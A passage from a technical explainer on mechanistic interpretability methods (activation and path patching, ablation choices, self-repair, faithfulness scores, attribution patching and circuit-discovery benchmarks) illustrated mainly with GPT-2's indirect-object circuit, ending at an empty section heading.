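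Wang and colleagues used this to find out what the four heads pass on. When they patched in outputs from sentences with different names in the same places, the logit difference fell only from 3.55 to 2.45. When they instead swapped the first two names, which moved the first occurrence of the repeated name without changing the name itself, the logit difference fell to −0.99. The heads mostly transmit where the repeated name first appeared and, to a lesser extent, which name it was. The formula 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name fitted the six combinations they tried with an average error of 7 percent of the clean score. In it, position and name are each +1 if original and −1 if inverted, and name is 0 if the name is unrelated.

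### Necessary or sufficient

The patch above puts corrupted activations into a clean run, which researchers call noising. It tests whether the patched components are necessary. The reverse, denoising, puts clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient. Zhang and Nanda (2023) denoised the same four heads, using the same one-word corruption, in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. The normalised logit difference returned to 1.04, a full recovery.

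The two directions agree here, but they need not. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why with a circuit in which C depends on A and B. Suppose that A and B are both on in the clean run and both off in the corrupted one:

| Circuit | Corrupted A in a clean run | Clean A in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | C switches off, so A looks necessary | C stays off, so A looks irrelevant |
| C = A OR B | C stays on, so A looks irrelevant | C switches on, so A looks sufficient |

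A researcher who only denoises misses A and B in the AND circuit, and one who only noises misses them in the OR circuit. Real models contain both arrangements. A head that needs both an earlier head's output and its own input resembles an AND, and two heads that do the same job resemble an OR.

Restoring one component can be sufficient to recover an answer even though the model needs other components to produce it. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Restoring only the neuron's clean value brings back "Prize", because that value already reflects the head's effect. Denoising therefore finds a cross-section of the circuit through which all the relevant information passes. The four heads in GPT-2 are sufficient in this sense, although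 earlier heads have to detect the repeated name and later ones have to write the answer.

### From heads to a circuit

An ordinary patch affects everything downstream, so it can't show whether one head influences another directly. Path patching limits the change to chosen connections. Wang and colleagues replaced one head's output, the sender's, with its output on a prompt with three unrelated names, and held every other attention head to its output on the original prompt. They let the MLP blocks recompute and recorded the resulting input to a chosen receiver. They then ran the original prompt again, changing only that receiver's input. If the logit difference falls, the sender influences the receiver by a route that passes through no other head.

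They worked backwards from the output in this way. They found three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, that directly raised the logit of the right name. These "name movers" gave that name 59 percent of their attention on average and copied whatever name they attended to. By path patching into the name movers' queries, they then found the four heads of the worked example, which shift the name movers' attention away from the repeated name. One step further back, they found heads that detect the repetition. The complete circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, including two "negative name movers" that lower the logit of the right name.

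This is closer to an account of a mechanism than a list of important heads would be, because Wang and colleagues also tested the links between heads and checked what the heads attend to and write. Their account implies that if the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating the other name too should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of wrong choices to 23 percent, while an extra sentence about John left it at 0.4 percent. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of adding such a sentence without knowing the circuit.

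### Scoring a set of components

The same normalisation works for any set of components S. Writing D for the mean logit difference and an arrow for a replacement,

necessity(S) = (D_clean − D_clean[S ← corrupted]) / (D_clean − D_corrupted),

sufficiency(S) = (D_corrupted[S ← clean] − D_corrupted) / (D_clean − D_corrupted).

A high necessity score may only mean that the model needs S for nearly everything. Zhang and Nanda note that GPT-2's first MLP block has a large effect on the output whatever the task. A third score therefore compares the task with an unrelated one, which needs its own pairs of prompts:

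specificity(S) = necessity(S) on the task − necessity(S) on the other task.

All three need a baseline, because replacing any 26 heads will do some damage. The researcher can draw random sets R with as many components of the same kind, preferably from the same layers, and report

excess(S) = score(S) − average score(R).

The share of random sets that score at least as high as S gives a p-value, like the one from random networks for probes. In *Query Circuits* (2025), random circuits scored between about 0.1 and 0.2 on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and ARC Challenge, so a circuit that scored 0.2 there would be no better than chance.

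A stricter test of sufficiency keeps the circuit and ablates everything else. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), which compares how vision-language models handle text and images, uses the formula

faithfulness = (D_circuit only − D_all ablated) / (D_full model − D_all ablated).

In denoising, clean activations pasted into a corrupted run can still influence the output through connections outside the circuit, according to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024). Ablating those connections on a clean prompt instead forces the information to travel through the circuit alone. *Query Circuits* adds the reverse test, removing the circuit and running the remainder. If the remainder does no better than a random circuit, that is evidence that the circuit is necessary.

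### What to put in place of an activation

Researchers use at least five kinds of replacement value. The simplest is zero, but Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on an activation's usual value as a kind of constant. Wang and colleagues instead used averages over prompts with three unrelated names, calculated separately for each template. This removes information about which name is repeated but keeps information about the grammar.

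Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that a replacement can do harm in two ways. It deletes the information the component carried, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure. It can also insert false or incoherent information, which they call spoofing. To minimise the second effect, they search by gradient descent for the constant that does the least damage,

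a* = argmin_a E[L(M(x with A set to a), M(x))],

where M is the model, A the component and L the loss relative to the model's normal output. They then compared the methods on single heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small in the indirect-object task:

| Replacement | Value | Damage from a*, as a share of this method's (median) | Rank correlation with the matched-prompt method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
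| Mean | Average over the task's prompts | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampled | Value from a random prompt of the task | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | a* | 100% | 0.907 |
| Matched prompt | Value from the same sentence with other names | 88.9% | 1 |

For the typical component, zeroing did nine times as much damage as the best constant, a*. Part of this gap is guaranteed, since no other constant can do less damage than a*. The rank correlations are more informative, because optimal ablation did not have to agree with matched prompts. Zeroing gives a noticeably different list of important components, so it is a poor choice when matched prompts are available. Optimal ablation is most useful for behaviours where nobody can write a good matching prompt.

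Researchers also have to choose how to corrupt the prompt. Some replace a word, while others add random noise to its vector. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on factual prompts like "The Eiffel Tower is in", restoring MLP layers of GPT-2 XL in groups of five. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 when they added noise, but hardly peaked when they replaced the Eiffel Tower with another landmark. Across group sizes, the peaks were two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

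They suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occur normally. On clean prompts about Mary and John, the name movers gave the right name 58 percent of their attention. Swapping the names also swapped the attention each received, but after noise the name movers split their attention almost evenly, with 26 percent on one name and 21 percent on the other. Restoring the four heads from the worked example then recovered only 0.49 of the logit difference, compared with 1.04 after a word replacement. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, however, replacing words gave sharper peaks than noise did.

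Patching can miss part of a circuit depending on which words are corrupted. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", they found at most one of the three name movers. Almost every version of the method found all three when they corrupted the first two names instead.

The result also depends on the output measure. Probability can't fall below zero, so using it can hide components that work against the right answer. In the corrupted runs, the right name had an average probability of 0.03, so a harmful head could lower it only slightly. Head 11.10, one of the two negative name movers, lowered it by only 0.022 and was missed, but measuring the logit difference detected it. Heimersheim and Nanda also trust the logit difference most, but warn that a patch that breaks the model may lower the wrong answer's logit and look like an improvement. Checking the two logits separately catches this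 and needs no extra forward passes.

### When other components compensate

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent, though they had expected the removal to ruin the model's performance. Other heads, which had contributed little before, now wrote the right name, and one of the negative name movers switched to supporting it. From this ablation alone, a researcher would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter.

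McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same thing on a larger scale, using a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family and 1,209 factual prompts. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output at a time with that layer's output on other prompts, then measured how much every later layer contributed directly to the logit of the model's top answer. When they replaced a middle layer's output, later layers restored about 70 percent of what the ablation had removed. A later attention layer sometimes contributed more than before, and late MLP blocks that normally lower the top answer's logit lowered it less. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suspected was the cause.

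Whole layers are large pieces to remove, so Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. They defined

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many later heads, but it varied a lot from token to token and sometimes exceeded what the head had contributed. The final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by its size, accounted for perhaps 30 percent of it. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division enlarges what remains. They concluded that no single mechanism was likely to explain the rest.

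Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, disagree. They argue that the later components are not reacting to damage at all, because they oppose the earlier one even in a normal run, and removing it leaves them with less to oppose. To test this, they asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true, using pairs of statements that differed in one fact. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict. They set these neurons to values between those for the true and false statements, and measured the contribution of later units at each step. A backup that switched on in an emergency should contribute nothing new at first and then jump. Instead, the contributions followed a straight line,

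E(λ) = own + γλ,

where λ is 1 in the normal run, 0 when the signal is neutral and −1 when it is reversed. A negative γ means that the unit works against the signal. Of 81 units, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were negative. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the values halfway between with a typical error of 9 percent of each unit's range.

On this scale, an ablation can reverse and exaggerate a signal rather than remove it. If a neuron's value is v after the ablation, m is the midpoint between its values on the two statements, and Δ is its value on the opposite statement minus its value on the current one, then λ = 2(m − v)/Δ. Suppose a neuron has the value 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives λ = 2 × (3 − 0)/(−2) = −3, which is well past a full reversal. The later layers then receive an exaggerated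 signal for "false", even though the researcher thinks she has deleted the information.

The straight lines are good evidence against an emergency switch in this task. That evidence doesn't yet extend to language models generally, because Ahmad and colleagues studied one kind of question with a one-word answer, and chose later units whose output directions were linked to words about truth or falsity. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten indirect-object heads they could test followed the rule, and all seven worked against the signal. Nobody has shown that the rule explains the irregular results on ordinary text.

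Compensation biases ablation scores downwards, so a small effect from a single ablation is poor evidence that a component is unimportant. McGrath and colleagues note that compensation is usually incomplete, so important layers still show up. A researcher can measure a head's direct effect by path patching to the output, which prevents other heads from compensating, or ablate groups of similar heads together.

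### Why faithfulness scores disagree

Wang and colleagues ablated everything in GPT-2 outside their 26-head circuit and recovered 87 percent of the model's logit difference. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came closer, within 0.1 of the full model's 3.56, but it described the model less accurately. When they removed whole classes of heads from both the smaller circuit and the full model, the model often kept working while the circuit failed. The smaller circuit probably scored so well because it left out heads that lower the right answer's logit.

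The larger circuit was also incomplete. When Wang and colleagues searched for the most damaging combinations of heads, they found some whose removal affected the circuit and the model very differently, with a discrepancy of up to 3.09. They had also left every MLP block in place throughout. GPT-2 can't do the task without the MLP blocks after the first layer, so the 87 percent depends heavily on blocks whose role is unexplained, as well as on the 26 heads.

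Miller and colleagues examined how much these faithfulness scores depend on how the test is run. They list six choices, including whether to ablate whole components or single connections, which values to insert, and at which token positions. Seven well-known studies had each used a different combination. Wang and colleagues, for instance, described their circuit as a set of connections but ablated whole heads to score it. When Miller and colleagues varied these choices on the indirect-object circuit and two others, the scores changed considerably, even when the variations seemed trivial.

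They think the ablation helps define the task, not that the circuits are fictitious. A circuit tested with averages over similar sentences only has to supply what varies among those sentences, because the averages still contain the grammar, while a circuit tested with zeros has to supply everything. So "87 percent faithful" is meaningful only if the ablation is stated too. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, reports scores under several ablations because relying on a single score can even reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods. If a circuit beats random ones under all of them, the choice of ablation matters much less.

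High faithfulness also doesn't show that a circuit is unique. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses the term "strong non-uniqueness" for cases where two circuits that share few connections both match the model's performance. The simplest example is an OR arrangement, where either branch alone would pass the faithfulness test.

### Finding a fact and editing it

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used patching with noise, which they called causal tracing, to study factual recall. Restoring the middle MLP layers at the last word of the subject often brought the right answer back. They then edited the weights of one of these layers to change facts, and the edits' success seemed to confirm that the facts were stored there.

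Peter Hase and colleagues questioned this inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). A successful edit at the traced layer does not show that an edit at another layer would have done worse. They compared tracing results with the success of edits at different layers and found that tracing did not help predict which layer was best to edit.

Better tracing would probably not solve the problem, because tracing and editing test different things. Tracing tests which activations carry the fact on its way to the output. An edit only has to write a new answer into the residual stream somewhere that later layers will pick it up, and it can do that without changing the place where the model looked up the old answer. The tracing may also have been at fault, since noise can inflate the peak, and so can restoring several layers together. For groups of three to ten layers, Zhang and Nanda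 found peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects, and the peak for single layers was weak.

The original patching result holds despite this criticism, because restoring those activations does restore the answer. But the result doesn't show that the fact is stored in that layer. Someone who wants to edit facts should try several layers and compare the edits directly.

### Do circuits hold on other prompts?

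Patching results come from particular prompts, and recent work suggests that small changes in wording can change them. Franco and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each indirect-object prompt and found that the circuits fell into distinct clusters. The clusters depended heavily on which name came first in GPT-2 small and on details of the wording in Pythia-160M. Heads in different clusters received different signals, which suggests that the models have several ways of finding the right name. A circuit averaged over all the templates may therefore be a mixture that the model doesn't use in full on any single prompt.

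By contrast, the models reused many of the same components across four languages, but the signals passing between those components were often specific to one language. Patching whole heads could therefore show that the same heads matter in Spanish, but not whether the mechanism is the same.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests circuits on variants of the prompts used to find them. In GPT-2, a circuit found with a gradient approximation on the standard two-person sentences had a faithfulness of 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people. The circuit hardly worked on its own prompts, so the lower score on three-person sentences is weak evidence that it failed to generalise. Another circuit, found on a different variant, scored 0.40 on that variant and 0.42 on the standard sentences. These figures suggest that researchers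 should check a circuit's score on its original prompts before drawing conclusions about transfer.

Evidence from a task closer to everyday use is more encouraging. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) looked for the circuit that models such as Llama 3 8B use to extract an answer from a given passage. Ablating the circuit's connections reduced accuracy on three existing question-answering datasets by more than ablating a random circuit did, so the circuit mattered beyond the prompts used to find it. The experiment tested only whether the models need the circuit, so it does not show that the circuit would be enough to answer those questions by itself.

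A fair test of generalisation needs prompts that weren't used to find the circuit, and a score for each type of prompt as well as the average. For the indirect-object task, the prompts need to include at least both name orders, new sentence structures and an extra person. The additional runs take minutes on a small model, so there is little reason to omit them.

### What a clean result supports

The four heads of the worked example are about as clean a case as patching provides, because the replacement changed the model's preference in both directions and used natural prompts that differed by a single word. The result shows at most that, in two-name sentences of the kind tested, giving heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 the outputs they would have if the other name were repeated is enough to reverse GPT-2 small's choice between the names, and giving them back their original outputs is enough to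 restore it. It doesn't show that these heads find the repeated name, that they do nothing else, or that GPT-2 relies on them in other kinds of text.

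## How far can gradient approximations replace a full patching sweep?

Attribution patching can replace a sweep of 100,000 forward passes with about 300. Its estimates are useful for picking out candidates but much less reliable as measurements, so a researcher still has to run some real patches, and how many depends on where the estimates go wrong.

### A straight line through a curved model

Let a be an activation in the run that the researcher is patching, a + δ the replacement from the other prompt, and M the quantity she measures, such as the logit difference. Taylor's theorem gives

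M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M(a)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms,

where ∇M(a) is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives. Activation patching measures the left-hand side. Attribution patching keeps only the first term on the right, the gradient times the difference between the two activations.

The terms that a gradient approximation drops can account for nearly the whole effect of a patch. When only one key changes, for instance, the weight that a head puts on that position is a sigmoid function of its attention score. Suppose the output equals this weight, σ(z), with z = 8 in the clean run and z = 0 in the corrupted one. Patching the corrupted score into the clean run lowers the output from 0.9997 to 0.5. But the sigmoid's slope at 8 is only 0.000335, so the estimated change is 0.000335 × (−8) = −0.0027, about 186 times too small. Patching the clean score into the corrupted run produces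 an overestimate instead. The slope at 0 is 0.25, so the estimated change is 0.25 × 8 = 2, about four times the actual change.

### Two ways to miss an important component

Flat attention is one of two causes of false negatives (important components with low scores) that Kramár and colleagues found in a 2024 study of attribution patching. Their correction recomputes the attention weights with the patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the steps after the weights. In the example, the weight changes by −0.4997 and the output changes one for one with the weight, so the corrected estimate is exact.

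The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a neuron adds 1.00 to the output directly, and later layers respond by subtracting 0.90. The true effect is 0.10, but if the gradient overstates the later layers' response by 10 percent, the estimate is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01. GradDrop corrects for this by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates. In a 32-layer model, blocking the layer that causes the cancellation gives 1.00, blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other 30 gives 0.01. Dividing the total of 1.30 by 31 gives 0.042, which is still too low but is about four times the original estimate, so the neuron moves up the ranking.

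Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching on models of up to 12 billion parameters. They ranked the components by estimated effect, patched them in that order, and counted the passes until they had patched the K components with the largest true effects. A perfect ranking would take K passes. On Pythia-12B, attribution patching needed fewer passes than every alternative they tried, including patching random subsets and patching blocks before splitting up the promising ones. The corrected version, AtP*, needed fewer still. A full sweep of this model would cover about 5.2 million combinations of neuron and position for a seven-token prompt. One badly ranked neuron can account for many of the passes in a search, because the researcher has to patch everything ranked above it first, but such neurons were a small minority.

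The attention correction brought most of the improvement for attention components. GradDrop is harder to justify because it needs 36 extra backward passes per pair on Pythia-12B. It also helps less on averages over many prompts, since cancellation tends to affect different components on different prompts. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend both corrections for a single pair, only the attention correction for attention components over many pairs, and plain attribution patching for neurons over many pairs. They are less confident about patching whole layers, where the change is bigger and a linear approximation is less accurate. They also found notably worse results on indirect-object prompts when they patched clean activations into corrupted runs, and could not explain why.

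### How large are the errors?

Kramár and colleagues assessed rankings rather than sizes. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared the estimates with exact patching for 14 combinations of model and task, using models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They took the average error on the five most influential components, as a share of the range of true effects:

| Task | Corruption | Models | Error |
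|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Names swapped | 5 | 15–22% |
| Choosing a larger number | Random token inserted | 4 | 7–44% |
| Factual recall | Random token inserted | 5 | 42–69% |

Patching effects look harder to estimate for facts than for names, but the two tasks also used different corruptions, and a random token may push the activations further. The ranking can still be good when the error is large. On factual recall in Gemma 2 2B, the error was 52 percent, but the rank correlation with exact patching was 0.72, the highest that Zhang and Wang report.

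They attribute most of the error to how later layers respond to the patch. The curvature at the patched component was almost uncorrelated with the curvature of the whole network (r = 0.04), and they conclude that local fixes such as those of Kramár and colleagues are incomplete. However, they left AtP* out of the comparison because it scores different units, and its attention correction recomputes the softmax instead of relying on the softmax's local curvature. Their result therefore doesn't undermine the evidence that this correction works for queries and keys.

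Zhang and Wang's own correction adds the second-order term, ½ δᵀHδ. On indirect objects in Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced the error from 19.8 to 8.4 percent, and splitting the patch into five small steps reduced it to 3.5. On the same task in Pythia-410M, the one-step version overshot and raised the error from 22 to 47 percent. A bigger drawback is that each head needs its own forward pass and two backward passes, whereas an exact patch of that head takes one forward pass and has no approximation error. Their reliability score, meant to flag the heads that need correcting, contains the same second-order term and so takes about as much computation. For a researcher who only wants the effects of individual heads, exact patching is the better choice.

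### From components to connections

Path patching tests the connections between components one at a time. If each head's query, key and value count as separate inputs, GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections, and a model with the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B has about 1.6 million.

ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), which Arthur Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, automates the search. As Barez and colleagues describe it, the algorithm starts at the output and works backwards, patching one connection at a time. If the output changes by less than a chosen threshold, the algorithm deletes the connection. Otherwise it keeps the connection and tests those that feed into it. Each test runs with the earlier deletions still in place, so the result depends on the order of testing as well as the threshold. Testing 1.6 million connections on 100 pairs would take 160 million forward passes, or about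 two months at the GPU speed assumed earlier. The real figure would be lower, because the algorithm doesn't need to test a component's inputs once it has deleted all the component's outgoing connections.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces each of these tests with an estimate. For a connection from component u to component v,

effect ≈ (a_u,corrupted − a_u,clean) · ∂M/∂(input to v).

The difference depends only on u and the gradient only on v, so two forward passes and one backward pass produce all the differences and gradients, which are then combined with dot products. For 1.6 million connections, the dot products add about 13 billion operations per token, a little less than another forward pass. Each pair therefore takes the equivalent of about four passes, or about 400 for 100 pairs.

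EAP has the same trouble with flat regions, where, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains, the gradient at a single point underestimates the effect of a connection that matters. The integrated-gradients version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted input x* and the clean input x. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) gives the formula for T points as

effect ≈ (u − u*) · (1/T) Σᵢ ∂M/∂v, evaluated at x* + ((i − 0.5)/T)(x − x*),

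where u and u* are the clean and corrupted activations of the sending component. The original implementation used i/T instead of (i − 0.5)/T. This looks trivial, but on the sigmoid example, with five points, the original spacing gives an effect of 0.30 and the midpoints give 0.4996, against a true value of 0.4997. Both take the same number of passes.

### The benchmark results

In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared ways of finding circuits. The four tasks were identifying indirect objects, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. They used four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and a fifth model trained to contain a known circuit. For each method, they built circuits containing from 0.1 to 100 percent of the connections and measured how faithful each circuit was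 when everything outside it took its value from a matched prompt. The scores below give the area between the curve of faithfulness against circuit size and perfect faithfulness, so lower is better. The last column averages the 11 combinations of task and language model they reported.

| Method | GPT-2 small, indirect object | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, indirect object | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, colours | Llama 3.1 8B, harder science | Average |
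|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuit | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 | Not run | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG (between inputs) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG (between activations) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.38 |

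Mueller and colleagues name EAP-IG with interpolation between inputs as the best method overall, but its average lead over plain EAP is small, and it did worse on two of the four columns shown. With their settings, it takes five backward passes per pair. The version that interpolates between activations repeats those five steps for every layer, for a total of 160 backward passes on a 32-layer model, and it was no better on average.

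The exact method's poor results on Qwen are surprising, since EAP is supposed to approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples because it was so slow. If so, a rough estimate over many prompts can be more useful than an exact measurement on a few. They also point out that testing connections one at a time may not predict what happens when many are cut together. Even perfect measurements of single connections would therefore not guarantee a good circuit. In the model with the known circuit, exact patching did worse than chance at picking out the right connections (AUROC 0.28, against 0.73 for EAP).

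Whole-component attribution ranks low partly because including one head counts as including all its outgoing connections, so its circuits grow quickly as heads are added. The low ranking is a reason to score connections when the aim is a small circuit, but it doesn't show that the method ranks heads badly.

### How stable are the circuits?

Attribution patching has no random seed of its own, and the same prompts and settings give the same scores. The variation comes from the choice of prompts and settings. (Methods that learn by gradient descent which connections to remove do depend on training randomness, which Barez and colleagues count against them.)

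Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied how much circuits vary between prompts for the same task. They applied EAP-IG to 1,000 examples of each of six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, and treated the top 10 percent of heads and MLP blocks on each example as its circuit. The components that appeared in at least half of a task's circuits made up a median of 88.6 percent of each example's circuit. For individual neurons, the figure was only 3.9 percent.

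The coarse circuits are stable but not very specific to their tasks. Ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating other tasks' circuits. Most of the shared parts were MLP blocks, which made up more than 93 percent of the EAP-IG circuits in the two Gemma models. Neuron circuits were much more task-specific. A researcher who finds the same heads and blocks on every prompt should therefore also score an unrelated task before calling them the circuit for a particular task.

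The choice of method matters even more. Li and Subramani repeated the work with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with another backward signal. For the same task, the circuits found by EAP-IG and relevance patching had a Jaccard overlap (components in both, divided by components in either) of 0.23. That is more than the 0.05 or so expected from random choices of a tenth of the components, but less than the 0.56 overlap between EAP-IG circuits for two *different* tasks.

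Changing the settings of a single method can also change which circuit it finds. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that switching EAP-IG from the sum of scores across examples to their median, and also changing the replacement activations, produced a circuit with an overlap of 0.086 with the typical circuit for a number-comparison task in a Llama chat model. A circuit found with one setting is therefore weak evidence about which components belong in the circuit, although the two circuits may both be faithful, since several different circuits can reproduce the same behaviour.

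Researchers can save each head's score on each pair, then resample the pairs many times to see which heads stay near the top. This takes no extra forward passes. Trying a second way of combining the scores also takes none.

### Screen, then patch

The obvious compromise is to estimate every effect and patch only the most promising components. For the 1,024 heads of the 8-billion-parameter model and 100 prompt pairs, the costs are:

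| Step | Forward passes |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching of all heads | 300 |
| Exact patching of the top 50 heads | 5,000 |
| Total | 5,300 |
| Full sweep, with unpatched runs | 102,600 |

The compromise needs about 19 times fewer passes than a full patching sweep and takes 3 minutes instead of 55. Adding GradDrop brings the total to 8,500 passes, still 12 times fewer than the full sweep. The attention correction doesn't matter here because it changes the scores of queries and keys, not of head outputs.

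Screening saves far more passes for neurons. The same model has 458,752 neurons, and patching all of them on 100 pairs would take 46 million passes, or 17 days. Screening them and patching the top 50 takes the same 5,300 passes as before, although a longer shortlist would be sensible.

Patching the shortlist exposes the false positives, but it can't recover a head that never reached the list. If the screen's recall is r, meaning that a share r of the important heads reach the top 50, then she misses a share 1 − r however carefully she patches. Suppose 20 heads matter, and each is missed independently of the others:

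| Recall of the screen | Important heads missed, on average | Chance of missing none |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 80% | 4 | 1% |

A recall of 95 percent is enough to find most of the important heads, but usually not to claim a complete list.

The published evidence on recall is fairly encouraging. Zhang and Wang found that, on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the top 20 heads by attribution included 19 of the top 20 by true effect. The missing one, head 4.11, helps detect the repeated name and ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution. A shortlist of 50 would have included it, but that is about a third of the model's 144 heads.

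*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) tested larger models. In Gemma 2 9B, patching the 256 highest-scoring neurons in a layer, out of as many as 14,336, found nearly all of the ten with the largest effects. Estimating effect sizes accurately across the whole layer was much harder. Reducing the average error to 1 percent took 32 patches per layer for subject–verb agreement, 2,416 for indirect objects and 5,664 for factual recall.

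Zhang and colleagues use some of the 256 patches on neurons from across the whole ranking, then shift every unpatched estimate by the median error in that sample. This lowered the average error by 17 to 26 percent at the same running time. The sample has to be representative. When they used the errors of the top-scoring neurons instead, the average error nearly doubled on two of the three tasks. The correction helps with estimating the sizes of many effects, but it does little for finding the top ten, which the shortlist already contained.

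A researcher could check for missed heads by patching a random sample of the 974 that didn't make the list, but this check is weak. If five important heads were missing, a random 50 would include at least one of them only 23 percent of the time. Patching each layer's leftover heads as a group tests all 974 with 3,200 passes, and she can then examine the heads in any layer where the group has a clear effect. Heads with opposite effects can cancel each other out within a group, so it helps to vary the groups. Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the leftover components and compare the subsets that include a given component with those that don't, which gives a statistical upper limit on the largest effect the screen could have missed.

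### What an unverified score supports

An attribution score measures how quickly the output would change if an activation on one prompt moved slightly towards its value on the other prompt. This is enough to rank components for testing and to report a component as a candidate. It isn't enough to claim that patching the component would change the output by the estimated amount, and in the sigmoid example the estimate is wrong by a factor of 186. Low scores are even weaker evidence, because flat regions and cancellation both produce them for components that matter.

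Once the researcher has patched the shortlisted heads, she can make an intervention claim about each one and report how well the estimates predicted the measured effects. Barez and colleagues suggest reporting the correlation between estimated and measured effects, along with the average error. Neither requires more patching, but both cover only the 50 highest-scoring heads, so they may overstate or understate the estimates' accuracy on the rest. To call the surviving heads a circuit, she has to patch them together, because their separate effects don't show how they behave as a group.

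## Does a model use the information that can be read from it?

A model may not be using a property even when the property can be read from an activation and patching that activation changes the output. Several studies have therefore read a property, changed it, and checked whether the output changed as expected for the new value. The results of reading and changing the property sometimes agree closely and sometimes disagree completely.

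### Where reading and intervening agree

The best-known case in which probing and intervention agree is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2022 on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. The training data contained only lists of squares, without the board or the rules, but the model learned to predict legal moves. Li and colleagues trained probes to tell from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was empty, black or white. Probes with a hidden layer did well, and linear ones did much worse. The team then edited the activations until the probe's output showed a disc of the other colour. The model's predictions mostly switched to the moves that would be legal on the edited board, even when no legal game could have led to that board.

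In 2023, Nanda and two colleagues found that the linear probes had failed because of their labels. The model tracks which discs belong to the player about to move, and that player changes every turn. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes worked very well, and adding a single direction was enough to flip a disc. The evidence is convincing because each edit should make particular moves legal or illegal, and general damage to the model would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

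The Jacobian-lens swaps, such as spider for ant, are a more recent example. If V is a matrix whose two columns are the lens directions of the old and new words, the swap is

c = V⁺h, h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c),

where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, c says how much of each direction the activation h contains, and σ exchanges the two amounts. In one experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude completed a couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight". The lens already showed "fight" at the start of that line. After a swap with "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the edit had also changed the word before the rhyme.

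Gurnee and colleagues also tested directions they had found without the lens. For 90 two-step factual prompts, they built a direction for the unspoken concept by averaging activations, then split it into a combination of up to 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for about 10 to 15 percent of the direction's variance, but swapping that part produced the intended answer in 61 percent of trials, about as often as swapping the lens directions themselves (60 percent). Swapping the remainder worked in 28 percent of trials, and in only 6 percent when the researchers held the concept's lens directions at their original values. Most of the averaged direction therefore had little direct effect on the answer.

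The agreement was weaker across a wider range of questions. Gurnee and colleagues applied the same swap, such as France for China, to prompts asking for a country's capital, language or continent, and made similar swaps for months, animals and number words. The expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept had been only weakly present in the lens. Countries had the strongest readings and swapped most reliably, while number words had the weakest readings and swapped poorly.

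### Readable but not needed

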